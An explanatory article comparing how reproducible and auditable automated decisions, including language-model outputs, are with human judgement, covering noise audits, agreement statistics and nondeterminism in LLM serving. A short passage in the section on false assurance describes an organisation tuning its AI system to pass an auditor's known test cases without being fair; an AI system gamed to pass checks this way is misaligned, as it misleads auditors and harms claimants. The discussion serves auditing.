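# Reproducibility and auditability of automated decisions compared with human judgement

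## What it means for a decision to be reproducible and auditable

Organisations now use software for many decisions that officials, adjusters and managers used to make alone, such as whom to interview or how much to pay on a claim. One common argument for this is that outsiders can check software in ways they cannot check a person. They can rerun it on the same file, keep a copy of everything that went into the decision, and test it on thousands of invented cases.

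A decision is reproducible if another party, given the same case and procedure, can reach the same decision. It is auditable to the extent that an outsider can establish how it came about and test whether the decider made it properly. A decision can be highly reproducible and auditable and still be wrong.

### One claim, three deciders

In July 2021 a driver ran into the back of a stationary car and injured a passenger, Mr Rabot. A medical report gave a prognosis of 8 to 10 months for his neck and back and 4 to 5 months for his knees. His claim went as far as the UK Supreme Court in *Hassam and another v Rabot and another* (2024), because English law values those injuries by two different methods. Regulations set a tariff for whiplash, which covers the neck and back, based on how long the injury lasts, with a small addition for minor psychological harm. A judge chooses the figure for the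 knees, guided by past awards and published brackets. The tariff gave £1,390. The district judge valued the knees at £2,500, deducted £790 because the two sums partly compensated for the same suffering, and awarded £3,100 in total.

An officer used discretion to decide one part of this claim, and a fixed formula determined another. Suppose an insurer also gives the file to a large language model (LLM), an AI model that is trained on text and produces its answer piece by piece, and asks it for a figure.

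*Repeatability* means that the same decider gives the same answer when shown the same case again. The tariff is completely repeatable. A judge's repeatability is hard to test, since a judge who sees the file twice will probably remember it. Anyone can test the model, but they first have to decide what counts as the same answer. The National Law Review points out that legal work rarely needs identical wording: "No" and "Unenforceable" are the same answer to a question about a contract clause. Models vary even by that looser standard. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) reports that leading models sometimes name a different winner when asked exactly the same question again, even on the setting meant to remove randomness.

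*Reproducibility* concerns whether a second party would reach the same decision. The distinction between repeatability and reproducibility comes from the science of measurement, whose vocabulary is maintained by an international committee, JCGM. Under JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement*, the procedure, operators, measuring system and location stay the same over a short time. For reproducibility, the operators, systems and locations can change. The article *Noise* in Harvard Business Review describes a failure of reproducibility. A customer of a financial firm accidentally sent the same application to two of its offices, whose staff were supposed to follow the same guidelines, and received very different quotes. Each office may have been consistent in its own decisions. *Assessing judges' use and awareness of cognitive heuristic decision-making* relays the observation that two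 judges who each apply a strict rule will still disagree if their rules differ.

Anyone with the table and the medical report can reproduce the tariff award, but the prognosis in the report is a doctor's judgement and can vary. Mr Rabot's prognosis of "8 to 10 months" straddles a boundary in the table, where the award was £895 for up to nine months and £1,390 for longer. For accidents since 31 May 2025, the figures are £1,025 and £1,595, according to the Ministry of Justice's *The whiplash tariff and guidance on minor psychological injuries* (2025).

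*Invariance* means that the decision does not change when only irrelevant features of the case change. A decider can be repeatable and still lack it. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (2026) tested LLM judges, which are language models used to grade, rank or decide between submissions. The models that the researchers ran themselves did no random sampling, so any change in their verdicts had to come from the text. Casual filler words, added at a realistic rate, flipped about 12 per cent of one Llama model's choices and about 2 per cent of a more robust GPT model's. The tariff avoids this failure because it does not take wording or names as inputs. Apart from an uplift of at most 20 per cent in exceptional cases, it also ignores most of what made one claimant's nine months worse than another's, because somebody decided that those differences were irrelevant.

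*Validity* means that the decision is right by the standard it is supposed to serve. For a whiplash injury of up to three months, the original tariff amount was £240, compared with £2,450 under the judges' earlier guidelines. The older figure served the common-law aim of full compensation, and Parliament deliberately set a lower one. Reapplying the tariff would not settle which sum a claimant ought to get.

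A decider can have all of the first three properties and still be worthless. In *How Much is a Human Right Worth?*, Pu, Gonzalez-Salzberg and colleagues (2026) collected 14,575 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights and asked various systems to predict what the Court awarded for suffering and other intangible harm. One baseline always predicts an award of zero. It is repeatable, anybody can reproduce it, and irrelevant details don't affect it. On 2,897 later cases, it missed the Court's figure by €11,713 on average. GPT-5.4, an OpenAI model from earlier in 2026, missed by between €16,266 and €25,438, depending on the prompt.

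That does not make zero a good award. The Court gave nothing in about a third of those cases and modest sums in most of the rest, so zero is seldom very far off, and the average error gives little weight to its failure to compensate a grave injury. On a measure that gives large errors more weight, GPT-5.4 with its best prompt roughly matched the zero award (€48,458 against €47,904). Pu and colleagues add that several awards may be legally defensible on the same facts. Their test therefore measures fit to the Court's past practice, which is only a proxy for validity.

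### Bias and noise

*Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021) popularised the division of error into bias and noise. *Bias* is the average error of a set of decisions, in a consistent direction. The term does not imply prejudice, although prejudice can cause bias. *Noise* is unwanted variation between decisions that ought to be the same. Collins's teaching notes, also titled *Noise*, use the example of a bathroom scale. A scale that always reads four kilograms heavy is biased, and one that gives a different reading each time the same person steps on it is noisy.

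The two parts add up in a simple way:

mean squared error = bias² + noise²

To see why, let t be the right award, x the award actually made, and m the average award. The error x − t is the sum of (x − m), the distance from the average, and (m − t), the bias. When that sum is squared and averaged over many awards, only the two squared terms remain, because distances from an average cancel out and the cross term disappears. Kahneman told Nesterak in *A Conversation with Daniel Kahneman About ‘Noise’* that the equation is "completely trivial" yet extremely important, since it puts noise on the same footing as bias.

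Suppose the right award is 100. A team of officers averages 100, with a standard deviation (the typical distance from the average) of 30, so their bias is zero and their mean squared error is 30², or 900. A machine always awards 120, so it has no noise, a bias of 20, and a mean squared error of 20², or 400. By this measure the machine does better, even though it never gives the right award, and it will continue to do better as long as its bias is below 30.

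The officers' spread in this example is realistic. If their awards follow a bell curve, two officers picked at random will differ by about 34 per cent on average, which is at the low end of the 34 to 70 per cent gaps Collins cites for decisions at two financial firms.

The verdict depends partly on how error is measured and how many officers decide each claim. Squaring makes one miss of 60 count as much as four misses of 30. With plain average error, the officers score about 24 and the machine 20, so the machine's lead is much smaller. If three officers decide independently and the organisation takes their average, their mean squared error falls to 300 and they do better than the machine. Who bears the error also matters. The officers' mistakes roughly cancel out in the budget, while the machine overpays every claim by 20, which adds up to 20,000 over a thousand claims. However, anyone who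 knows about the machine's constant error can subtract it, which isn't possible with the officers' random errors.

Noise has parts of its own. Wahid, Fuller and Fuentes (2024), in *Precision in the Face of Noise*, give the division in short form: noise² = level noise² + pattern noise². Level noise is the difference between deciders in their general severity. Pattern noise is the difference in how they treat particular cases. A grid of deciders against cases, which Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024), in *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, use for their own measurements, makes both visible. Here two officers price the same two claims:

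| | Claim 1 | Claim 2 | Officer's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer A | 130 | 90 | 110 |
| Officer B | 70 | 110 | 90 |
| Average for the claim | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Officer A's average award is 10 above the joint average and Officer B's is 10 below, so level noise is 10. After adjusting for this difference, A gives 20 more than expected on the first claim and 20 less on the second, and B does the reverse, so pattern noise is 20. The squares of level noise and pattern noise, 100 and 400, add up to 500, which is the average squared distance of the four awards from the average for their claim.

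The third part is occasion noise, the variation in one person's decisions from one occasion to another. *How noisy is your company*, in strategy+business, gives the example of a radiologist who reads the same mammogram differently on different days. Wahid and colleagues count occasion noise as part of pattern noise, and a grid filled in only once cannot separate it from an officer's stable preferences. Officer A may consistently favour claims like the first, or may have been in a good mood, and the only way to find out is to have A judge the same claim again.

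Sunstein (2022) wrote in *Governing by Algorithm?* that "Algorithms eliminate noise". This is true of a tariff but needs qualifying for a language model. Using a single model for every claim removes level noise, because there is only one decider, but the model's decisions can still vary from run to run. If two insurers use different models, there are again differences between deciders.

Noise can be measured without knowing the right answer. In a noise audit, an organisation gives the same realistic cases to people who do the same job and looks at how much their answers vary. The Uncertainty Project's *Noise Audit* advises keeping the participants apart while they answer and getting the sponsors to commit beforehand to accepting the results. Bias is harder to find because someone must know the right answer. A noise audit would find no noise in a machine that always awards 120, even if the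 right award was 100.

### Measuring agreement

Many decisions are yes or no, and noise in them appears as disagreement. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of cases on which two deciders give the same answer. Two deciders can score high on it without examining the cases, because if both nearly always say yes, they will nearly always agree.

Cohen's kappa, a statistic from 1960, corrects for this. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* gives the formula as kappa = (p_o − p_c) / (1 − p_c), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_c is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In the table below, two officers decide 100 claims in each of two offices. Each officer grants half of the claims on which they disagree.

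| | Both grant | Both refuse | They differ | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Office with mixed claims | 45 | 45 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Office that grants nearly everything | 88 | 2 | 10 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.23 |

In the second office, each officer grants 93 claims in 100. By chance alone, both would grant about 0.865 of the claims (0.93 × 0.93) and both would refuse about 0.005 (0.07 × 0.07), so they would agree on about 0.87. The observed agreement of 0.90 is barely higher. Of the 12 claims that at least one officer refused, both refused only 2.

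Researchers disagree about whether to trust the agreement rate or Cohen's kappa. *Clinicians are right not to like Cohen’s κ* separates agreement, an absolute measure, from reliability, a relative one, and explains how high agreement can occur with a low kappa. The agreement rate is more useful to a claimant who wonders whether another officer would have made the same decision, while kappa is more useful to someone who wants to know whether officers can tell good claims from bad ones. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns that kappa is highly sensitive to how common each answer is, and that readers cannot reliably compare it across studies. Readers can calculate both measures if a study publishes the full table of the officers' decisions.

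Kappa can detect agreement that comes from giving every claim the same answer. A machine that grants every claim agrees with either officer in the second office 93 per cent of the time, but its kappa is zero. Neither statistic can detect a shared mistake, so two officers trained from the same faulty manual would score 1.

### What an auditor may ask for

An auditor checking a particular decision can ask for four things, and the three deciders in the compensation claim differ widely in how well they provide them.

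The first is a record of the file as the decider saw it, the rule or model version in force, the settings, and the result. If the organisation could have edited the record afterwards, the auditor may also want a commitment, which is a published cryptographic fingerprint of a file or procedure. The fingerprint doesn't reveal the contents, but it lets the auditor detect later changes.

An auditor who has the record can try to replay the decision by running it again from its stored inputs and checking whether the result is the same. This takes seconds for the tariff, but a judge's decision cannot be replayed this way. A language model falls between the two. Pu and colleagues warn that its output may vary from run to run even with the randomness setting at zero, so a replay that gives a different result does not prove tampering.

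The clearest advantage machines have over human decision-makers is that they can be tested on altered versions of the same case. Huang, Shamim and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Binary*, gave six language models sixteen versions of each of 1,388 vehicle insurance claims, for a total of 133,248 evaluations. They changed the claimant's gender field and the matching name (James, Mary, Alex or Taylor), and they included or left out the name and a written account of the accident. A human adjuster would notice being shown the same crash photograph sixteen times. This was a black-box audit, in which the auditor sees only the system's answers to chosen inputs, and the auditor did not need to know the correct payout. In one set-up GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, offered on average $288 more to "Taylor", gender not specified, than to "Mary", female, for the same damage. Because the payout tests compare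 averages, a model could pass them even if changing the claimant's details raised some individual payouts and lowered others in equal measure.

The judge does best on the last point, giving reasons. In the case that the Supreme Court heard together with Mr Rabot's, the same district judge set £840 for whiplash and £3,000 for the other injuries, then deducted £1,040 for overlap and awarded £2,800. The Court of Appeal's majority held that such a deduction must not take the total below the amount for the other injuries. Because the judge showed the calculation, any reader can see that the award was £200 below that minimum.

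Language models can also write reasons for their predictions, but Pu and colleagues found that these reasons often looked plausible while the predicted amounts were badly wrong. In one case with 195 applicants, the Court awarded €7,500 in total, but a model predicted €1.5 million, apparently because it multiplied a sum per person by the number of applicants.

### Two routes to false assurance

Every check tests for a property, and its specification states precisely what that property is. A passed check can create false assurance, which is confidence that the result does not support, in two ways. The specification may be wrong, so that the check works as designed but tests a different property from the one people rely on it for. The check may also be gamed, which happens when someone with a stake in the result learns to pass it without having the property it is meant to detect.

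The insurance study contains an example of the first. An audit that compared only men with women, and gave the models full information, would have cleared all six. Three of the six showed significant gaps once Huang and colleagues added the other gender entries and varied the information supplied. They call the narrower audit's result a "false sense of fairness", and it required no cheating. An insurer could also learn that the auditor will send only claims from "James" and "Mary", and adjust its system until those two match. That audit would find no gap either. Better-chosen test cases would fix the first audit, but they would do little for the second if the auditee, the organisation being audited, could also find out about them in advance.

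## How much human decisions vary, and what can be checked in them

The *Harvard Business Review* article *Noise* describes noise audits at two financial firms. Managers wrote realistic case files, and about 70 employees at one firm and 50 at the other spent half a day putting a dollar figure on two to four of them. To prevent collusion, the organisers did not tell them that the study was about consistency. The organisers measured the gap between each pair of employees by dividing the difference between their two figures by the average of the two, so $600 and $1,000 are 50 per cent apart. The average gap was 48 per cent at the first firm and 60 per cent at the second, while executives had expected 5 to 10 per cent. The gaps were similar among staff with five or more years in the job, at 46 and 62 per cent.

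An audit of an insurance company gave similar results. According to strategy+business, the median difference was 55 per cent between underwriters pricing the same policy and 43 per cent between adjusters settling the same claim. The two financial firms are anonymous and the article does not include their case files, so outsiders cannot repeat those audits or see how difficult the cases were. Outsiders can inspect studies of judges more easily.

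### Criminal sentences

*The Second Circuit Sentencing Study* (Partridge and Eldridge, 1974) describes how federal trial judges in New York, Connecticut and Vermont tested their own consistency in 1974. Fifty judges received reports on defendants, five a week for six weeks, and said what sentence they would impose. The first 20 reports came from real cases, with names and dates changed, and represented the courts' ordinary work. In 16 of the 20, the judges did not all agree on whether the defendant should go to prison. In an extortion case, the sentences ranged from 3 years to 20 years plus a $65,000 fine. Even without the five harshest and five most lenient sentences in each case, the judges still disagreed about prison in 12 of the 20.

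The judges may have taken less care than usual because no defendant would go to prison as a result of these answers, and Partridge and Eldridge thought this might exaggerate the disagreement a little. But every judge read an identical report, whereas in real courts different probation officers may describe similar facts differently, which could increase disagreement.

Clancy, Bartolomeo and colleagues (1981), in *Sentence Decisionmaking*, took the question to the whole country. Interviewers visited 264 federal judges and asked them to sentence offenders in 16 invented cases, each described by seven facts. Using the answers of 208 judges, the researchers worked out how much of the variation came from each source:

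| Part of the sentence | Facts of the case | Judge's general tendency | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prison term | 45% | 21% | 34% |
| Supervised time | 1% | 55% | 44% |
| Fine | 4% | 38% | 58% |

The middle column is level noise. An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing depends on another. Interactions accounted for 34 percentage points of the variation in prison terms, and about 23 of those were pattern noise, meaning interactions between the judge and a particular fact. For example, some judges saw a much bigger difference between bank robbery and fraud than others did. With the 21 points of level noise included, at least 44 per cent of the variation depended on the judge, almost as much as depended on the case. Seven facts are far fewer than a real file contains, and Clancy and colleagues treat their figures as indicators, not precise measurements.

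Partridge and Eldridge also found that almost all judges were relatively severe in some cases and relatively lenient in others. A court could compensate for a judge who always adds a year, but not for one whose severity changes with the case in unknown ways.

### Asylum decisions

Researchers can sometimes measure this variation using real cases instead of invented ones. If a court assigns cases at random, each judge should receive a similar mix over time, so large differences between judges' overall results must come mainly from the judges. *Refugee Roulette* (Ramji-Nogales, Schoenholtz and Schrag, 2007) applied this idea to US asylum claims, including 140,000 decisions by 225 immigration judges. Colombian applicants in Miami had a 5 per cent chance of success before one judge and 88 per cent before another in the same building.

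*Asylum Success Still Varies Widely Among Immigration Judges* (2024), from TRAC, a research group that analyses government records, shows that the gaps have persisted. Denial rates among San Francisco judges ranged from 1.3 to 91.6 per cent over six years. Some of this variation may not be noise, because some judges handle specialised caseloads and a court with 50 judges is more likely to contain extremes than a court with five. Denial rates also don't measure pattern noise, since two judges who each refuse half of their applicants may be refusing quite different people.

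More recently, the judges have become more alike in how often they deny claims. In June 2026 they denied 94 per cent, according to TRAC's *Asylum Denials Rise to 94% Amid the Remaking of the Immigration Court* (2026). Over two fiscal years 279 judges resigned or lost their jobs, and three-quarters of the 130 who had been deciding cases since 2021 now denied a larger share of claims than before. Two judges who each denied 94 per cent of claims at random would still agree about 89 per cent of the time, so greater agreement is no evidence of more accurate decisions.

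### Second readings in medicine

Some of the best evidence of occasion noise comes from pathologists, who diagnose disease from tissue samples. Slides look much alike, so a pathologist may not recognise one seen months earlier. In a study that Collins cites, pathologists rated the severity of the same biopsies twice, and the correlation between their two sets of ratings was only 0.63, where 1 would be perfect.

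Pathologists repeat some diagnoses much more consistently than others. *Photon Absorption Remote Sensing Imaging of Breast Needle Core Biopsies* cites research in which pathologists re-read breast samples they had already diagnosed. They gave the same diagnosis again for 92 per cent of invasive cancers and 84 per cent of cancers still confined to the milk ducts, but for only 53 per cent of samples with abnormal cells that were not cancer.

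Differences between doctors can be just as persistent. In *How Reliable Is Ki-67 Immunohistochemistry in Grade 2 Breast Carcinomas?*, 15 Swiss pathologists estimated how many cells in a tumour were dividing, which helps doctors choose a treatment. Four months later they scored the same tumours again and disagreed as much as before, with kappas between 0.01 and 0.04. The researchers then tried to correct each pathologist's scores for a personal tendency to count high or low, which they had measured on other tumours. This did not reduce the spread, so, as with the judges, such tendencies were not the main source of disagreement.

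### Two committees, the same papers

Sentencing exercises and repeat readings usually have no consequences for anyone, but in 2014 the organisers of NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, audited live decisions by sending about a tenth of the submitted papers to two separate committees. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, report that the committees disagreed on 43 of 166 papers, or 26 per cent.

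The 2021 organisers repeated the experiment on a larger scale without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, found that the committees disagreed on 203 of 882 papers, or 23 per cent. Committees accepting the same share of papers by lottery would have disagreed on 35 per cent. These two rates give a kappa of about 0.34. Most of the agreement was on papers that both committees rejected. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected about half.

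Many of these papers were borderline. If near-misses count as agreement, the rate of disagreement falls to 16 per cent. But on 24 papers, both committees were unanimous and reached opposite conclusions.

Cortes and Lawrence also split the variance in the 2014 reviewers' scores into three parts. Qualities of a paper that all reviewers recognised accounted for 1.28, a reviewer's general generosity for 0.24, and a reviewer's individual opinion of the particular paper for 1.27. The organisers adjusted the scores for generosity, but about half of the remaining variance still came from personal opinion.

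To see whether the reviewers' scores predicted anything, Cortes and Lawrence counted citations seven years later. Scores and citations were not significantly correlated among 414 accepted papers, but they were among rejected papers, so the reviewers seem to have been better at recognising weak work than at ranking good work. Citations are a crude measure of quality, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge. They also warn against pursuing consistency for its own sake, since two committees that selected papers by the number of references would agree perfectly.

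### Formulas against experts

Paul Meehl's *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954) reviewed about 20 studies in which clinicians and statistical formulas predicted the same outcomes, such as success in training or a return to crime. In all but one, the formula did about as well as the clinicians or better. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies and found formulas about 10 per cent more accurate on average. Formulas were substantially better in 33 to 47 per cent of the studies, depending on the analysis, clinicians were substantially better in 6 to 16 per cent, and the two were about equal in the rest.

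A formula can outperform the person it copies. In *Man versus model of man* (1970), Lewis Goldberg used the judgements of 29 clinical psychologists who had tried to tell psychotic from neurotic patients using 11 scores from a personality test. For each psychologist, Goldberg fitted a formula to predict their judgements, without using the true diagnoses. The psychologists' judgements had an average correlation of 0.28 with the true diagnoses, compared with 0.31 for the formulas' predictions.

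To see how this is possible, think of each judgement as the sum of two parts:

judgement = the person's usual weighting of the facts + everything else

"Everything else" includes mood, fatigue and slips, as well as any real insight into an unusual case. The formula keeps only the usual weighting. If the remainder is unrelated to the truth, the person's accuracy equals the formula's accuracy multiplied by the correlation between the person and the formula. For example, if the formula has a correlation of 0.40 with the truth and the person has a correlation of 0.80 with the formula, the person's accuracy is 0.40 × 0.80, or 0.32. The person is more accurate than the formula only if the insight in the remainder improves accuracy more than the noise reduces it.

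The formula also copies the person's consistent mistakes. If a loan officer always undervalues self-employed applicants, a formula fitted to that officer's decisions will too. Goldberg's formulas did only slightly better than the psychologists, and Robyn Dawes showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that giving the test scores equal weight did a little better than those formulas, at 0.34. A formula fitted to the true diagnoses reached 0.46. Removing noise therefore helped much less than learning from the right answers, which many organisations do not have.

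### Why a person is hard to audit

People tested for repeatability may remember their first answers, and waiting before the retest only partly solves this problem. In *Concordance and Reproducibility of Melanoma Staging*, pathologists saw the same skin samples again after at least eight months. After such a long wait, an auditor cannot tell whether a different answer reflects a passing mood or a real change of mind.

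Testing invariance is harder still. Partridge and Eldridge wanted to know whether certain facts affected sentences, so they wrote two versions of each of the last ten of their thirty reports. In one pair, the only difference was whether the defendant pleaded guilty or was convicted at trial. Half the judges received one version and half the other. This can reveal an average effect across the group, but it cannot show what any one judge would have done with the other version. Judges' time also limits the number of cases a study can use. The thirty reports amounted to about half a year's normal sentencing for each judge.

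Asking people for their reasons does not reliably show how they decided. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) describe shoppers who were asked to choose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. The shoppers tended to pick the pair on the far right, but none of them mentioned its position as a reason. They may have been sincere, since people can believe an explanation that has little to do with what influenced their choice.

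Kleinberg, Ludwig, Mullainathan and Sunstein (2018) argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* that discrimination can be easier to detect in an algorithm's decisions than in a person's. When a rejected applicant sues an employer, the court has to infer the manager's reasons, which the manager may conceal or not know. People who build an algorithm have to choose explicitly which outcome to predict, which information to use and which past cases to learn from. An investigator can examine each choice, change an applicant's details and run the case again, or retrain the system without a suspect piece of information. For example, if an employer trained its system to predict managers' ratings instead of sales, the investigator can find out whether that choice disadvantaged women.

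The argument was made on the condition that the organisation keeps the training data and a record of the design choices, and that investigators can access both. Otherwise an algorithm can be as opaque as a manager. An employer that rents a general-purpose language model only partly meets this condition. It can keep its instructions and the applicants' files, but it does not have the training data and cannot retrain the model to see what would change.

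### How much the human remedies remove

Guidelines narrow the range of permitted answers. Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein's *Noise* cites an estimate that the expected difference between two federal judges' average sentences was 17 per cent, or 4.9 months, before mandatory sentencing guidelines took effect in 1987. It fell to 11 per cent, or 3.9 months, in the following years. Differences grew again after the Supreme Court ruled in 2005 that judges no longer had to follow the guidelines, according to a Sentencing Commission study summarised in Ankney's *If You're Unlucky or Black*. Guidelines can also suppress differences that ought to matter, as the whiplash tariff does.

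Independent second opinions can remove a good deal of error when a reliable reference answer exists. In *External quality assessment (EQA) program*, a study of breast cancer tests in China, agreement with the reference scores was 81 per cent for single readers and 91 per cent for readings that included a second opinion. The evidence is less clear when the second reader's answer replaces the first. In *Second Diagnostic Opinion by Experienced Dermatopathologists*, specialists disagreed with the original diagnosis in 68 of 121 cases of skin tumours. The specialists may well have been right, but the study used their own opinion as the standard.

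Regular discussion among colleagues does not necessarily make their decisions consistent. For years, judges in the Eastern District of New York had consulted two colleagues before passing sentence. They still disagreed widely when they decided alone in the 1974 study, so Partridge and Eldridge doubted that the meetings had given the judges a common approach.

Averaging has the most predictable effect. The average of n independent judgements has a standard deviation 1/√n times that of a single judgement. *Bias Has Been Overestimated at the Expense of Noise* (Conversable Economist, 2019) quotes an interview in which Kahneman says that Google's use of at least four independent interviewers cuts the spread of errors at least by half, and that averaging 12 underwriters would eliminate noise. By the formula, four fully independent interviewers would halve the spread, but 12 underwriters would still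 leave 29 per cent of it, and more if they shared the same training or had talked to each other. Averaging would not reduce any bias they had in common.

*Appeal* is difficult to compare with the others because higher courts see only the cases brought to them. It can reduce noise in later cases if the higher court lays down a rule, as the Court of Appeal did on overlapping injuries. It also changes the average outcome, because only the losing side gets a second chance. The 2021 NeurIPS organisers generally accepted a duplicated paper if either committee wanted it, which let in 92 papers that would otherwise have been rejected. The second committee could not overturn a wrong acceptance by the first unless someone found a fatal flaw.

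Dismissing the judges who are outliers is a cruder way to make a court's decisions consistent. According to WashU's *Repairing the U.S. asylum system*, the law professor Stephen Legomsky feared that politicians would respond to research on asylum disparities this way, at the expense of judges' independence.

### Does the noise literature oversell automation?

The *Harvard Business Review* article calls replacing human judgement with algorithms the "most radical solution" to noise. It reports that algorithms were more accurate than professionals in about half of several hundred contests and roughly tied in the rest, and it counts the ties as wins for the algorithms because algorithms are cheaper. This summary leaves out the minority of studies in which Grove and colleagues found that clinicians did substantially better. The article accepts that formulas may not suit cases whose facts are hard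 to code, or decisions that depend on negotiation, and says managers should be able to overrule them.

A review in the Michigan Law Review, *Shutting Out Noise and Understanding Artificial Intelligence*, objects that the book *Noise* treats machine learning as if somebody had written the rule. A machine learning system derives its rule from examples instead of following steps chosen by a programmer. Many finished systems still return the same output for the same input every time. But two companies that train on different examples can end up with different rules, so their systems can decide the same case differently, as two people can.

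The reviewer also questions the definition of noise as *unwanted* variation. If some judges are lenient and others average, someone has to decide why leniency is the problem. Prejudice also does not always appear as statistical bias. If only some judges are harsher towards defendants of colour, their harshness can appear as pattern noise. A formula fitted to the whole court's past sentences could then apply a weaker form of that harshness to every defendant.

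Studies comparing formulas with experts have used predictions that researchers could later check, such as whether a patient was psychotic or a student would do well. No later event reveals the correct prison sentence or compensation for a knee injury. A noise audit of those decisions can show that people disagree, but not that a formula would decide better.

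## Why the same AI model can answer the same case differently

A fixed formula such as the whiplash tariff gives the same result every time it is applied to the same facts. A language model is also a fixed calculation, though a far longer one. The service built around it can still return different answers to the same case file.

### Random choice of words

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and the software turns these scores into probabilities. The software then picks one token, adds it to the text, and repeats the calculation on the longer text.

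A setting called temperature controls how the software picks each token. At temperature 1 it draws at random according to the tokens' probabilities, and at temperature 0 it always takes the most probable one. Suppose an insurer's model gives "accept" a probability of 0.7 and "refuse" 0.3. At temperature 1 it would refuse the same claimant in three runs out of ten on average, and two runs would disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). At temperature 0 it would accept every time.

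*The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) measured this variation in two LLM judges at temperature 1. On average, about 14 per cent of their verdicts changed from one run to another. Verdicts hardly changed on many of the 29 tasks, but on a few they were close to a coin toss.

Users cannot always turn the randomness off. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran their LLM judges at temperature 0, except for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, which accepts only temperature 1.

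### Rounding and the order of addition

If the scores never changed, temperature 0 would always give the same text. But the scores can shift slightly, because computers keep only a limited number of digits and round off the rest. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4:

(1,000 + 4) + 4 = 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down to 1,000 both times

1,000 + (4 + 4) = 1,010, because 1,008 rounds up to 1,010

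The correct answer is 1,008. Real computers usually keep more digits, but the order still matters. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, gives an extreme example. It takes eight numbers whose true sum is zero, adds them in 10,000 random orders, and gets 102 different totals.

Each of a language model's scores depends on many long sums, so a different order of addition can change its last digits.

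### How other people's requests change an answer

Rounding does not cause variation on its own, since a computer that adds the same numbers in the same order makes the same rounding errors. Thinking Machines Lab repeated one large multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics processor (GPU), the kind of chip that runs most language models, and every result matched exactly. Engineers had often blamed the GPU's many cores, which work in parallel and may finish in a different order each time. According to the post, the calculations that a model uses to answer a request avoid this problem, and the main cause is how busy the server is:

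1. Requests from many users reach the server, which processes them in batches. Batches are larger at busy times.
2. In a large batch, each core can work out whole sums for different requests. In a small one some cores would have nothing to do, so the software splits a long sum between several cores and then combines their partial totals.
3. Splitting the sum changes the order of addition, which changes the rounding and shifts the scores slightly.
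4. Usually the same token still has the highest score. If two were almost tied, the other may now come out ahead.
5. The model continues from whichever token the software picked, so the rest of the answer can change too.

No information passes from one customer's file to another's. The server would give exactly the same outputs if it received the same requests in the same batches, but an auditor rerunning one claim cannot recreate the other requests the server received at the time.

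To measure the effect, Thinking Machines Lab gave an open model, Qwen3-235B, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0. The model produced 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. After that, Feynman's birthplace was given as "Queens, New York" in 992 responses and "New York City" in the other 8.

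Both are correct, so 80 different texts do not mean 80 different answers. Different wording can still change a decision, because a model often writes an assessment before it gives a verdict. If a near-tie early in the assessment leads the model to call a knee injury "moderate" instead of "minor", the compensation figure may change too. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is especially pronounced in reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer. It also reports that changing the number or type of GPUs could change the response.

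The fix is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, a property called batch invariance. With this change, all 1,000 Feynman texts came out identical. The change also made the server slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, 1,000 answers took 26 seconds with the ordinary software, 55 with the first batch-invariant version and 42 with an improved one.

Outsiders cannot confirm that batching explains the variation in closed commercial models. Ayyagari (2026), in *Pinned and Still Unstable*, measured the variation on Google's cloud platform and considers batching and differences between machines likely causes. Some models use only some of their parts to process each token, which may also cause variation because the choice of parts can depend on the other requests in the batch.

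### Deterministic serving in 2026

By 2026, organisations that ran open models on their own computers could choose software with a deterministic mode, designed to return the same output for the same input. Two widely used programs, vLLM and SGLang, had one. vLLM's documentation page *Batch Invariance* describes a single setting that turns the mode on and lists NVIDIA, AMD and Intel chips among the supported hardware. Earlier vLLM documentation listed only newer NVIDIA chips.

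These modes did not remove every source of variation. In *Vosti*, Qin, Du and colleagues (2026) checked whether token scores stayed identical to the last bit when they changed the batch, fed in a long prompt in pieces, or let the server reuse stored work from an earlier request. Three of the four deterministic set-ups passed every test on a Llama model, but all four failed some tests of every kind on a Gemma model. This standard is stricter than most decisions need, because a tiny change in a score often doesn't change which token is chosen.

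Qin and colleagues also built their own program, Vosti. It has computer-checked proofs that batching and stored work cannot affect a request's scores, provided that parts such as the compiler work correctly. Vosti passed all 5,488 of their comparisons on seven models. It generated text faster than vLLM's deterministic mode but slower than SGLang's deterministic mode and both programs' ordinary modes.

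Reduced speed is the main obstacle to wider use of deterministic serving. In a test in *LLM-42* (2026), one request that needed a deterministic answer forced its whole batch through slower routines and cut the server's output by 56 per cent. The paper suggests this may be why operators mostly kept deterministic serving for debugging and verification. *CoRun* (2026) reports losses of up to 74 per cent and proposes a method that loses less speed by padding batches so that they keep the same shape.

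An insurer that runs an open model itself can decide whether to accept this trade-off, but one that rents a closed model cannot, because it has no way to change the provider's software.

### When the model behind a name changes

Replaying a decision also requires the same version of the model. A provider may later update the model offered under a general name, or it may offer dated versions that stay fixed.

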